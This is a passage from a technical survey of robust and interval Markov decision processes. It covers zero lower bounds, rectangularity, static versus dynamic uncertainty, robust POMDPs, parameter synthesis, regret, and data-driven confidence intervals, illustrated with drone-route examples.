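An engineer who is unsure whether a transition exists might give it a lower bound of 0. Slides from PRISM use a two-state example to show the difficulty this causes. At each step, the system moves to the goal with a probability in [ε, 0.1] and otherwise stays where it is. For any ε above 0, however small, the system eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. But if ε is 0, nature can choose 0 at every step, and the robust value drops to 0.

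With a deadline, there is no such jump. Within 100 steps, the guaranteed probability is 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.01 for ε = 0.0001 and falls smoothly to 0 as ε does. The jump arises only for properties without a deadline, which depend on the graph of possible transitions.

For this reason, the usual definition of an interval MDP requires every transition either to be impossible in all the models or to have a lower bound above 0. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval MDP stable if it meets this condition and unstable otherwise. The paper studies ω-regular properties, which include everything expressible in linear temporal logic, such as the requirement to return to base infinitely often.

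In a stable interval MDP, every model has the same graph, so the program can analyse any one of them as an ordinary MDP to find the states from which some policy satisfies the property with probability 1. The quantitative problem is then to maximise the worst-case probability of reaching those states.

This shortcut can give the wrong answer for an unstable interval MDP. In an example by Bahmani and colleagues, the agent must visit certain states infinitely often and chooses between actions a and b. Action b leads to certain success with probability 1/3 and to failure with probability 2/3. After action a, nature can always send the run back to the state where the agent chose, so a never guarantees that the run reaches the part where success is certain. The shortcut therefore selects b and returns 1/3. But a run that nature sends back forever also satisfies the requirement, and always choosing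 a guarantees success with probability at least 2/3.

Zero lower bounds also affect which automata the model checker can use. A model checker usually translates a temporal-logic formula into an automaton, which reads the run and records how far it has met the requirement. Many compact automata have to guess, for example that the run has just left a region for the last time. For ordinary MDPs, the guesses of automata called good-for-MDPs do not distort the computed probability. Bahmani and colleagues prove that these automata also work for stable interval MDPs. In unstable ones, nature can cut off transitions, so the guesses have to succeed against an opponent, which requires a stronger class called good-for-games. The engineer can also use a deterministic automaton, which never guesses but may be exponentially larger.

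For the stable case, Bahmani and colleagues provide two algorithms. The first is a version of value iteration that keeps a lower and an upper estimate for each state and stops when they meet. In some models, loops can prevent the upper estimate from falling far enough, so the algorithm multiplies it by a factor slightly below 1 at each update. The result never exceeds the true robust value and comes as close as desired if the factor is close enough to 1. The second algorithm gives exact values. It starts with an arbitrary choice for nature, then repeatedly finds the agent's best response and improves nature's choice until nothing changes.

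Both algorithms were tested on drone and spacecraft models with up to 14.9 million transitions. On one 1,600-state model, the second algorithm converged after about five rounds, although each round took longer than an update of value iteration. All the test models were stable, so the experiments don't show how well the harder case scales.

What the engineer knows about the physics often determines whether the intervals include zero. Bahmani and colleagues compare two ways of turning a continuous system into an interval MDP by dividing its space into regions. If the system is linear and its equations are known apart from the noise, enough samples make all the lower bounds positive. If the dynamics are nonlinear and unknown, and the engineer knows only a limit on how sharply they vary, some intervals may include zero.

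A common workaround is to raise each zero lower bound to a tiny positive number. In PRISM's *Autonomous drone*, a tutorial on interval models, the minimum is 0.0001. This makes little difference for a property with a deadline. If each action has one such transition, a minimum of ε changes the result over n steps by at most nε. Without a deadline, the workaround can produce a false guarantee because it assumes that the transition exists. If a door may be permanently locked and the engineer gives each attempt to open it a success probability of at least 0.0001, the model checker will report that a robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1.

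### How hard the exact answer is to compute

One update of robust value iteration takes little computation for intervals and L1 sets, but an exact answer may require many updates. The difficulty of the whole problem depends on who controls the actions.

If the actions are also outside the designer's control, the worst case is the worst combination of actions and probabilities. Suilen and colleagues explain that when both choices share one aim, as here, the problem reduces to linear programs of manageable size. Puggelli and colleagues (2013) showed how to use this kind of convex optimisation to verify properties in PCTL, a temporal logic with probability thresholds, in polynomial time. Their result covers convex sets, in which any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed, including interval and L1 sets.

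When a designer chooses the actions and nature works against them, the same approach leads to a problem that is no longer convex. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies this case for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come. The sets are polytopes, meaning that linear inequalities define them. Calculating what a fixed policy guarantees takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a given value is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proof of a positive answer in polynomial time. If the discount factor is fixed in advance, an algorithm that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy also takes polynomial time.

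If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which would settle a long-standing open question. In a parity game, two players move a token around a numbered graph forever, and the largest number that appears infinitely often decides who wins.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar division for ω-regular properties. For a fixed memoryless policy, an algorithm computes the exact worst-case probability in polynomial time. It first finds the states from which nature can violate the property with certainty. It then treats probability as a flow through the model and uses a linear program to find how much of it nature can direct into those states. When the agent also has choices, deciding whether a given probability is achievable is in both NP and coNP,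 which means that positive and negative answers both have short proofs. This problem is also at least as hard as the same question for parity games with random moves, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

Asadi and colleagues find the best policy by repeating two kinds of improvement. They first look for an action with a better worst-case value one step ahead. If there is none, they look for groups of states with equal values where a different choice would satisfy the property with certainty as long as the run stays in the group. The second kind of improvement covers actions that look no better after one step but lead to a better loop.

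An older method turns the robust MDP into an ordinary game in which nature chooses among the corners of each set, the extreme distributions that can be mixed to give all the others. A set can have millions of corners. If an action has 21 successors, each with an interval from half to one and a half times 1/21, the set has almost 3.9 million. In tests with a limit of 120 seconds, the older method failed beyond a few hundred states on models where the number of successors grew with the size of the model, while the new algorithm handled up to about 1,200 states. On a grid world with at most three successors per action, the older method was about ten times faster and solved models with more than 10,000 states.

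The environment may also contain other agents that make their own decisions. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) adds intervals to games in which several players move at the same time. A property to verify might be that a drone reaches its target with probability at least 0.95 whatever the other aircraft do. If the players' aims are directly opposed, nature can be treated as part of the opponent, and He and Parker report that verification performs about as well as it does without intervals.

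If the players' aims only partly conflict, He and Parker look for an equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A robust equilibrium must remain an equilibrium for all the probabilities in the set. It may not exist even if every model has an equilibrium, because strategies that are stable in one model may not be stable in another. He and Parker's method requires all lower bounds to be positive.

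### What current tools can check

An interval in PRISM's modelling language takes the place of a single probability. One segment of the windy route could be written like this:

`[fly] s<100 -> [0.995,0.999]:(s'=s+1) + [0.001,0.005]:(crashed'=true);`

The user then asks for the worst-case or best-case probability and can obtain the policy that achieves it. Suilen and colleagues reported in 2024 that PRISM and Storm both supported basic model checking for interval MDPs, and that PRISM had slightly more support for modelling them. Storm had better support for parametric MDPs, in which several transitions can share one unknown number. IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package, was one of the newer tools for interval models. Suilen and colleagues also reported that tools needed better support for L1 sets and for a wider range of properties, including temporal logic.

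A year later, interval MDPs were still the only robust MDPs that PRISM supported, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025). He and Parker have since built their method for interval games into PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for several players. The algorithms of Bahmani and colleagues and of Asadi and colleagues are implemented in separate research software.

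The PRISM tutorial shows how a robust policy can change with the amount of uncertainty. A drone flies through a 5-by-6 grid, where the wind may push it sideways or hold it in place. The direct route runs along the left edge, close to some obstacles, and a detour goes round them on the right. The probability intervals for the wind get wider towards the right, where the engineer knows less about it. The detour is better when the uncertainty is small, but above a certain level the direct route gives a better guarantee, despite the obstacles, because the engineer knows more about the wind there.

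### Caution and ties

Abate and colleagues raise two objections to policies chosen for the worst case. First, they may be too cautious. The wind does not depend on which policy the drone follows, so planning only for the worst wind in the set can reduce performance in the conditions the drone actually meets. Second, a worst-case criterion cannot distinguish between policies with the same worst-case performance, even if one is better in every other model.

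In an extreme example of such a tie, an agent has two actions for reaching a rewarding state. One succeeds with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and neither action ever succeeds, so every policy is optimal by the worst-case criterion, although the action with probability 2ξ is better for every other value of ξ.

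Abate and colleagues break such ties using dominance. A policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case always exists, provided that nature's choices in different states are independent.

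Finding a best-effort policy often takes only a second run of value iteration. The program first finds all the policies with the best worst case, then selects those with the best best case. If only one policy remains, it must be best-effort, because any policy that strictly dominated it would have worst and best cases at least as good and would also have been selected. If several remain, the program compares how quickly their values change as the probabilities move away from the two extremes.

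To test this, Abate and colleagues used a grid on which a robot sometimes slips and stays in place. For each direction, the robot had one action with a known probability of slipping and another whose probability might be the same or lower. The two actions were equally good in the worst case, but only the uncertain one could do better, so only it was best-effort. PRISM's choice between them depended largely on the order in which the model listed them. On a grid of 10,000 squares, its policy used the uncertain action in 21% of the squares when that action was listed second and in 85% when it was listed first. After the second run, the policy used the best-effort action everywhere, and the total time in one test rose from about 49 to 54 seconds.

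This resolves the objection about ties but does little to reduce excessive caution. The drone's sheltered route has a worst case of 0.80 and the windy route 0.606, so there is no tie to break. The best-effort policy still takes the sheltered route, even though the windy route might succeed with probability 0.905. Abate and colleagues suggest that future work could also consider policies whose worst case is only slightly below the best, but 0.194 is a large gap. The operator would need a narrower interval to justify the windy route by its worst case. A lower bound of 0.9978 would be enough, since 0.9978¹⁰⁰ = 0.802.

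## Whether the unknown probabilities may vary independently

Robust value iteration finds the worst distribution for each state and action separately. The result is exact only if these worst cases can all occur together. Suppose a drone has to fly through two gates in a crosswind, and a wind direction that makes one gate easy makes the other hard. The drone passes the first gate with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, where x is unknown but lies in [0.1, 0.9].

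If the program treats the two probabilities as independent, the worst case is 0.1 at both gates, which no real wind could produce, and the guaranteed probability is 0.01. With a single x, the drone succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which has its minimum of 0.09 at the two ends of the range. The best case also changes, from 0.81 to 0.25. If the operator requires a probability of 0.3, the independent model can't determine whether the drone meets the requirement, although no value of x meets it.

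Sharing an unknown probability between states does not always change the worst case. On the windy route, the worst case is 0.995¹⁰⁰ whether the 100 segments share one unknown probability or each have their own, because it occurs when every segment takes the lowest value. Sharing matters when the worst case would require the same unknown to be high in one place and low in another.

### Two forms of rectangularity

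Write U for the uncertain transition set and U(s, a) for the distributions it allows after action a in state s. The set is (s, a)-rectangular if it is the product of these smaller sets over all states and actions:

U = ∏ U(s, a)

Nature can then combine any distribution from one U(s, a) with any distribution from another. Interval MDPs and the L1 sets described earlier have this form.

The set is s-rectangular if U = ∏ U(s), where the product is over states only and each element of U(s) gives a distribution for each action available in s. Nature's choices for two actions in the same state may depend on each other, but its choices in different states must be independent. Every (s, a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

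Suilen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three sets for the same small model, which has two actions, a and b, in one state and a single action in another. Each action has one unknown probability.

| Action a, first state | Action b, first state | Action in other state | Form of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in [0.1, 0.9] | y in [0.1, 0.9] | z in [0.1, 0.9] | (s, a)-rectangular |
| x in [0.1, 0.4] | 2x | z in [0.1, 0.9] | s-rectangular only |
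| x in [0.1, 0.4] | 2x | x | neither |

The two gates belong in the last row, because one unknown affects two different states.

### Whether nature sees the action first

In an s-rectangular model, it matters whether nature chooses before or after it sees the agent's action. In another example from Suilen and colleagues, each action leads to an outcome worth either 50 or 100. Action a leads to 50 with probability x, and action b leads to 100 with the same probability x, which lies in [0.1, 0.9].

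If nature sees the action, it chooses x = 0.9 after a and x = 0.1 after b. The expected reward is 0.9 · 50 + 0.1 · 100 = 55 in both cases. If nature must choose x without seeing the action, its best choice is x = 0.5, and the agent's expected reward is 75 whatever it does.

To secure the 75, the agent has to toss a coin. If it always picks a, nature can set x to 0.9 without needing to see anything, and the agent is back to 55. A fair coin gives an expected reward of 75 for every x, since whatever x takes from one action it adds to the other. The update for s-rectangular models therefore searches over probabilities σ(a) for the actions instead of over single actions:

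xₖ₊₁(s) = max_σ min Σₐ σ(a) Σ pₐ(s′) · xₖ(s′)

Here nature chooses the distributions pₐ for all actions together from U(s). In an (s, a)-rectangular model, nature gains nothing from seeing the action, because it can choose the worst distribution for each action in advance.

The right version depends on the environment. The wind at a junction does not react to a coin toss inside the drone's controller, so 75 would be the right figure there. A human opponent who watches the drone turn before reacting is closer to the version with 55.

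### One choice or a new choice at every visit

A run may return to the same state many times. Under static uncertainty, nature chooses a distribution for each state and action once and keeps it for the whole run. Under dynamic uncertainty, it may choose again at every visit. Badings and colleagues describe the static case as having one true model, selected at the start. A car's unknown mass is static, while wind strength may change between visits to the same state.

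The two terms come from Iyengar, whose 2005 article grew out of a technical report, *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002). He proved that if the set is (s, a)-rectangular and the agent uses a memoryless policy, the policy guarantees the same discounted reward under both kinds of uncertainty. Suilen and colleagues mention a similar result for reachability in interval Markov chains. The two kinds of uncertainty give the same result because the agent faces the same future every time it returns to a state, so a distribution that is worst at one visit is also worst at the next.

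The argument fails if the future depends on more than the state. Suppose a robot has to enter a lift at the second time step, because the lift goes to the wrong floor at the first. Each attempt to enter succeeds with a probability p in [0.4, 0.6], and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It therefore needs one failure followed by one success. Under static uncertainty, p is the same for both attempts, and the worst case is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24. Under dynamic uncertainty, p can be 0.6 at the first attempt and 0.4 at the second, which lowers the worst case to 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. If the robot could also use another lift, with a known success probability of 0.2, it should prefer that lift under dynamic uncertainty but not under static uncertainty.

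Temporal-logic requirements often cause the same problem. The policy has to track how much of the requirement the run has met, so the same physical state can occur with different tasks remaining. Value iteration then usually lets the unknown probabilities vary separately for each combination of state and memory, as in the dynamic case. The result is still a valid lower bound under static uncertainty, because the dynamic case includes every fixed choice of probabilities, but it may be too low.

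### When the agent cannot see the state

Memory also matters in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that may fit several states. A robust POMDP adds a set of possible transition probabilities. Since past observations help the agent infer its current state, it may act differently on two visits to the same state, and nature's best choice of distribution may differ between those visits.

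*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) reports that static and dynamic uncertainty can lead to different optimal values for robust POMDPs. Suilen and colleagues note that this can happen even if the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular. Existing algorithms differ in which kind of uncertainty they assume and do not state their assumption, so two programs may return different values for what looks like the same model. Bovy and colleagues introduce a property called stickiness, which specifies when nature's choices become fixed and covers a range of assumptions between static and dynamic. According to Suilen and colleagues, static and dynamic uncertainty still give the same optimal value for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon if the set is (s, a)-rectangular and nature has no memory.

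What nature can observe has to be part of the model too. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, give the agent and nature separate observations. They assume dynamic uncertainty, (s, a)-rectangular sets that are polytopes, and a nature that sees the agent's action. They prove that such a model is equivalent to a game in which nature replies to each action by picking a corner of the polytope, possibly at random. The translation works in both directions, so known results about the games carry over. For reachability, they are as follows:

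| Question about the agent's policy | Both see the state | Only nature sees the state | Neither fully sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can every possible run reach the goal? | Linear time | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| Can runs reach the goal with probability 1? | Linear time | Exponential time | Open problem |
| Can the probability meet a given threshold? | NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

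"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every model. Suilen and colleagues point out that finding optimal policies for ordinary POMDPs over an infinite horizon is already undecidable, so the uncertain probabilities are not the cause. The linear running times assume that the input lists every corner of every set, and that list can be very long.

### The computational cost of dependence

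For an agent that does see the state, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out what kind of policy is sufficient and how hard it is to calculate what a given policy guarantees. Their results, as Suilen and colleagues summarise them, apply to discounted rewards under static uncertainty:

| Set | Form | Sufficient policies | Evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | (s, a)-rectangular | Memoryless, no randomness | Polynomial time |
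| Convex | s-rectangular | Memoryless, randomised | Polynomial time |
| Convex | Neither | History-based, randomised | NP-hard |
| Not convex | (s, a)-rectangular | Memoryless, no randomness | NP-hard |
| Not convex | s-rectangular | History-based, randomised | NP-hard |
| Not convex | Neither | History-based, randomised | NP-hard |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem. NP-hardness describes the hardest cases of each kind, and other cases can be easier. For example, if a nonconvex set is a short list of distributions for each state and action, the program can try them all.

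Without rectangularity, history helps because experience in one state provides information about another. If a drone has failed several times at the first gate, x is probably low and the second gate is probably easy. A policy with memory can use this to choose between the second gate and a detour.

A short construction shows why the problem is hard. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C", all of which must be true. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies the formula is a standard NP-hard problem. The construction turns the formula into a Markov chain that picks a clause at random and visits three states, one for each of its terms. At a state for A, the run fails with an unknown probability x_A between 0 and 1, and at a state for "not A", it fails with probability 1 − x_A. A run that doesn't fail at any of the three states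 reaches the goal.

If nature can reduce the probability of reaching the goal to 0, every clause contains a term at which failure is certain, and setting those terms to true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment lets nature reduce the probability to 0. Finding the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, even though the agent has no choices to make. The problem would be trivial if nature could choose separately at each state, because nature could then make failure certain at every state.

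### What independence gives up

An engineer can enlarge a dependent set to the smallest rectangular set that contains it, called its rectangular hull. For the two gates, the hull lets each probability vary independently over [0.1, 0.9]. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) explains that value iteration on a non-rectangular set actually solves the problem for the set's s-rectangular hull. This gives only a bound on the true value, and the resulting policy is too conservative and may do badly on new data. The paper also describes an approximate method that keeps the dependence. The method expresses a policy's value as an optimisation problem and makes it manageable by allowing only solutions that depend linearly on the unknowns.

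The hull is still safe to use for verification because it contains every model in the original set. Like other overly general models, it can cause false alarms, for example when a requirement fails only if both gates have probability 0.1.

Assuming a dependence that does not hold is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose the engineer assumes a single x, but turbulence behind the first gate can also make the second one hard. If both probabilities are 0.1, the drone succeeds with probability 0.01, below the guaranteed 0.09. Assuming a dependence therefore requires evidence about the environment, such as physics or data on the shared unknowns. Without that evidence, it is better to assume independence, even if the resulting guarantee is weaker.

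### Parametric MDPs and parameter synthesis

A parametric MDP can conveniently express such dependence. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an MDP whose transition probabilities are polynomials over a finite set of parameters. Giving every parameter a value produces an ordinary MDP. The model of the two gates has one parameter, x, and uses the polynomials x and 1 − x.

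The question that researchers usually ask about these models is different from the robust one. Robust verification asks whether there is a policy that meets the requirement for all allowed parameter values. Parameter synthesis, as Suilen and colleagues define it, asks whether there are parameter values for which all policies meet the requirement:

- Robust verification: ∃ policy ∀ parameter values
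- Parameter synthesis: ∃ parameter values ∀ policies

Synthesis is useful when the engineer can choose the parameters, such as how often a device resends a lost message, but does not control the choices that the policies represent.

Neither answer implies the other. If the drone has to use the gates and the required probability is 0.2, synthesis succeeds because x = 0.5 gives 0.25, but robust verification fails because x = 0.1 gives 0.09. If the drone also has a detour that works with probability 0.8, and the required probability is 0.5, robust verification succeeds because taking the detour meets the requirement for every x. Synthesis fails because a policy that uses the gates succeeds with probability at most 0.25, whatever the value of x.

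Suilen and colleagues report that synthesis for memoryless policies without randomness is NP-complete if the number of parameters is fixed. With any number of parameters, it is complete for the class ETR, named after the existential theory of the reals. The basic problem in this class is to decide whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities, such as x(1 − x) ≥ 0.2. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that this basic problem is NP-hard but solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Winkler and colleagues prove ETR-completeness for several variants of synthesis.

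Parameter lifting, one of the common techniques that Suilen and colleagues list, makes such models easier to analyse. It divides the parameters' values into small ranges and ignores the dependence within each range. For the gates, an engineer can split [0.1, 0.9] at 0.5. In the lower half, the first gate has a probability of at least 0.1 and the second at least 0.5, so their product is at least 0.05. The upper half gives the same bound. Eight ranges of width 0.1 raise the bound to 0.08, and ranges of width 0.01 raise it to 0.089, close to the exact 0.09. The method becomes harder to use with many parameters, since ten parameters with eight ranges each give over a billion combinations to check.

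### Regret and dependence over several steps

The engineer can also reduce conservatism by changing the objective. The regret of a policy in a given model is the difference between the best value that any policy achieves there and the value of the policy in question:

regret(π, P) = max V(π′, P) − V(π, P)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A minimax regret policy makes the largest regret over all models in the set as small as possible.

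Suppose that new data narrow the probability of crossing one segment of the windy route to [0.997, 0.999]. The robust policy still takes the sheltered route, since 0.80 is better than the windy route's worst case of 0.740. But if the true probability is 0.999, the sheltered route has a regret of 0.105, while the windy route's regret is at most 0.060. An operator who must commit to one route and wants to minimise the maximum regret therefore takes the windy one, even though its guarantee is lower. With the original range of [0.995, 0.999], the windy route's regret could reach 0.194, so the sheltered route is better by both criteria.

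Dependence complicates regret in the same way as it complicates the worst case. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states that minimising the maximum regret exactly is intractable for dependent uncertainties. Treating the uncertainties as independent adds models that cannot occur to the set, which overestimates the regret and can lead to an overly conservative policy.

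The paper proposes a compromise in which nature may choose a new model only every n steps. The agent picks an option, a plan for the next n steps, and nature must keep the same model until the agent has carried it out. The program treats each option as a single action in a larger model and runs a version of robust value iteration on that model. With n = 1, every step is independent. As n grows, nature becomes weaker and the problem approaches the original one, but the number of possible options grows rapidly.

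How much this helps depends on where the dependence lies. Suppose that a drone has to pass four gates with probabilities x, x, 1 − x and 1 − x, in that order, where x is again in [0.1, 0.9]. The effect of n is already visible in the worst-case probability of passing all four:

| Steps before nature may choose again | Calculation | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 | 0.0001 |
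| 2 | 0.1² · 0.1² | 0.0001 |
| 3 | (0.1² · 0.9) · 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.1² · 0.9² | 0.0081 |

Keeping the dependence over two steps does not help here, because each pair contains two gates of the same kind and nature can make both hard. If the gates alternated between x and 1 − x, two steps would be enough to reach 0.0081.

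## Deriving the uncertain set from data

An interval such as [0.995, 0.999] sometimes comes from an expert or a physical theory. More often, the operator has a log of test flights and must work out from the number of crashes how high or low the true probability might be.

### From counts to a guarantee

The standard procedure assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The engineer chooses a total error δ, which is the highest acceptable probability that the resulting set misses the true transition function. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe essentially these steps:

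1. For each state s and action a, count how often the system took a in s (n) and how often it then moved to each next state s′ (k).
2. Estimate each transition probability as p̂ = k/n.
3. Divide the allowed error equally among the m unknown probabilities, which gives each an error of γ = δ/m.
4. Around each estimate, compute an interval that contains the true probability with probability at least 1 − γ.
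5. Run robust value iteration on the resulting interval MDP.

The probability that at least one of the m intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, m · δ/m = δ. The true transition function is therefore in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, in which case the robust value is a lower bound for the real system.

For step 4, Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval:

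p̂ ± √( ln(2/γ) / 2n )

The Clopper–Pearson interval takes more computation but is usually narrower. It contains every probability under which a count of k or more and a count of k or less would each occur with probability at least γ/2.

Suppose the drone's operator has seen 20 crashes in 10,000 crossings and chooses δ = 0.01. If all 100 segments have the same crash probability, there is only one unknown, because the probability of a safe crossing is 1 minus that of a crash.

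| Method | Interval for one segment | Guaranteed probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | [0.9817, 1] | 0.158 |
| Clopper–Pearson | [0.99654, 0.99896] | 0.707 |

Both guarantees are below 0.80, so the robust policy takes the sheltered route.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that all segments are alike. Without it, the operator has only 100 crossings of each segment and an error of 0.0001 for each interval. Even with no crashes in those crossings, the lower bound for each segment would be 0.906, and the guarantee for the whole route would be 0.00005.

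### What the confidence refers to

The 0.707 means that, if the interval is right, at least 70.7% of flights along the windy route arrive in the long run. The 99% means that if many operators each recorded 10,000 crossings and followed the same procedure, about 99% or more of them would get an interval that contains the true probability. An operator can't tell from the calculation whether theirs is one of the exceptions.

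The 99% is also not the probability that the true value lies between 0.99654 and 0.99896, given these 20 crashes. To calculate that probability, the operator would need to assign probabilities to the possible values before seeing the data.

If the intervals contain the true values, the lower bound holds for every policy, so the operator can choose the policy with the best bound without increasing the chance that the bound is wrong. This avoids a problem with single estimates, where choosing the action that looks best favours actions whose values are overestimated.

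A PAC guarantee usually also includes a precision ε, so that the reported value is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For properties without a deadline, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) presented what they call the first practical algorithm with such a guarantee for MDPs, in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. Earlier methods could take longer than the age of the universe on models with a handful of states, while theirs often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

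### How many samples an interval needs

Solving Hoeffding's formula for n gives the number of samples needed for an interval of p̂ ± w:

n = ln(2/γ) / 2w²

For w = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the engineer needs about 3.8 million samples of a single action. Halving w quadruples that number. The error probability has much less effect because it appears inside a logarithm. Dividing an error probability of 0.001 among 10,000 transitions raises the requirement only to 8.4 million samples per action, but each action in each state needs that many.

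Showing that a failure is rare can take much less data. If the true failure probability were 0.001 or more, the probability that 6,905 trials all succeed would be at most 0.999⁶⁹⁰⁵, which is just under 0.001. An operator who sees no failure in 6,905 trials can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001.

This claim needs fewer samples partly because it is one-sided, but mainly because counts of very rare or very common events vary less than counts of events with probability near 1/2. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when counts vary less. Hoeffding's interval has the same width whatever the estimate, so it has to be wide enough for a probability near 1/2. For such a probability, even the Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 2.7 million samples to reach ±0.001.

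### Using the structure of the model

In *What Are the Odds* (2024, later in QEST+FORMATS 2025), Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft measured how many samples better statistics could save. Their baseline used Hoeffding's inequality and divided the error equally among all transitions. Replacing Hoeffding's interval with Clopper–Pearson reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44.

Knowledge of the graph saved more samples. If an action has only two possible successors, one interval determines the other. Some states reach the goal with certainty or never reach it, so the probabilities in those parts of the model don't affect the answer. The program can also merge a chain of states and estimate the probability of passing through the whole chain. Combining such improvements with a better interval reduced the number of samples needed to learn all the probabilities in a model by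 a factor of 1.75 on average.

The savings were larger when the aim was to check one property. For each of nine model and property pairs, Meggendorfer and colleagues ran the baseline on a fixed set of samples, then looked for the smallest subset that made their method at least as precise. The savings ranged from a factor of 2 to 134 (455 samples instead of 61,140), and six of the nine exceeded 10.

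### Checking the data more than once

The operator who plans 6,905 trials may see one failure and decide to continue to about 9,230, because a single failure in that many trials would also support the claim that the failure probability is below 0.001. Each test alone has an error probability of at most 0.001, but the operator now has two chances to make the false claim. If the true failure probability is exactly 0.001, the operator makes it with probability 0.0017.

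*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) finds this mistake in most published methods that alternate between sampling and verification. These methods stop when the result is precise enough but use the full error probability δ at every check. With standard intervals and no limit on the number of checks, the interval will almost certainly exclude the true probability at some point, so the proofs behind these methods are invalid. In practice, Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which programs based on Hoeffding's inequality consistently failed, because its intervals are so wide.

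One remedy is to divide the error among the checks, for example δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on. Another is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the series. One way to build it is to test every candidate value q for an unknown probability:

1. Before each sample, predict the outcome from the samples so far.
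2. After the sample, divide the probability that the prediction gave to the outcome by the probability that q gives to it.
3. Multiply these ratios together, and reject q if the product ever exceeds 1/δ.

If q is the true value, the product has an expected value of 1 at every step, and the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The values not yet rejected form the interval.

On standard benchmark models, the best new method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the most efficient method for each model. For the method of Ashok and colleagues, which the researchers reimplemented with some corrections, this ratio was 50. Part of the difference came from how the older method scheduled its checks and divided its error, since a conventional loop with a better schedule and Clopper–Pearson intervals had a ratio of 5.9.

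### Transitions that nobody has seen

When the property has no deadline, all of these methods need some knowledge of the graph, because the answer can depend on whether a transition exists. Kueffner and colleagues point out that no finite number of samples can rule out an unseen transition if its probability may be arbitrarily small.

An engineer who does not know the graph can instead use a minimum probability, p_min, for any transition that exists, but this value has to come from outside the data. Once the lower bounds for the observed successors of an action add up to more than 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another successor. In the patrol example, the robot leaves through an open door with probability 0.0001 per step. If the engineer knows that no transition is rarer than that, about 69,000 steps from one state, all with the same outcome, would rule out another outcome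 with 99.9% confidence.

### Intervals that can follow a change

The procedure so far assumes that the probabilities stay the same. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that can adapt when they change. It starts with very wide intervals for all unknown transitions. It then repeatedly collects runs, updates the intervals and computes a new robust policy, and the user can stop it at any time. To explore, it follows the policy that would be best if the probabilities were as favourable as the intervals allow.

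The update starts from a set of prior estimates instead of a single one. Each transition has an interval [a, b] and a strength, which is the number of earlier observations that the interval counts for. The strength is itself a range, initially 5 to 10. After k occurrences in N new samples that agree with the interval, the new bounds are

(10a + k) / (10 + N) and (10b + k) / (10 + N)

If the new samples fall outside the interval, the program uses the lower strength, which gives the old interval less weight. The interval can then move or widen.

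These intervals are easy to update but do not have a fixed confidence level. Suppose the operator starts with [0.0001, 0.9999] and sees 499 safe crossings and one crash. The new interval is [0.9784, 0.9980]. If the true probability is 0.999, the interval excludes it, although one crash in 500 crossings is quite likely at that value. The 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data is [0.9852, 0.99999]. Meggendorfer and colleagues also point out that the linear update rules out a PAC guarantee.

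Suilen and colleagues compared this method with PAC intervals, single estimates and UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also explores optimistically. They changed UCRL2 to return a robust policy instead of its usual optimistic one. They tested six environments, including two versions of a betting game, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The linear update was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment. In a chain of 30 states where a failed move sends the agent back to the start, the linear update recovered from early bad estimates after about 100 runs, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. Single estimates sometimes predicted better performance than the policy achieved, while the three interval methods usually, but not always, gave cautious predictions.

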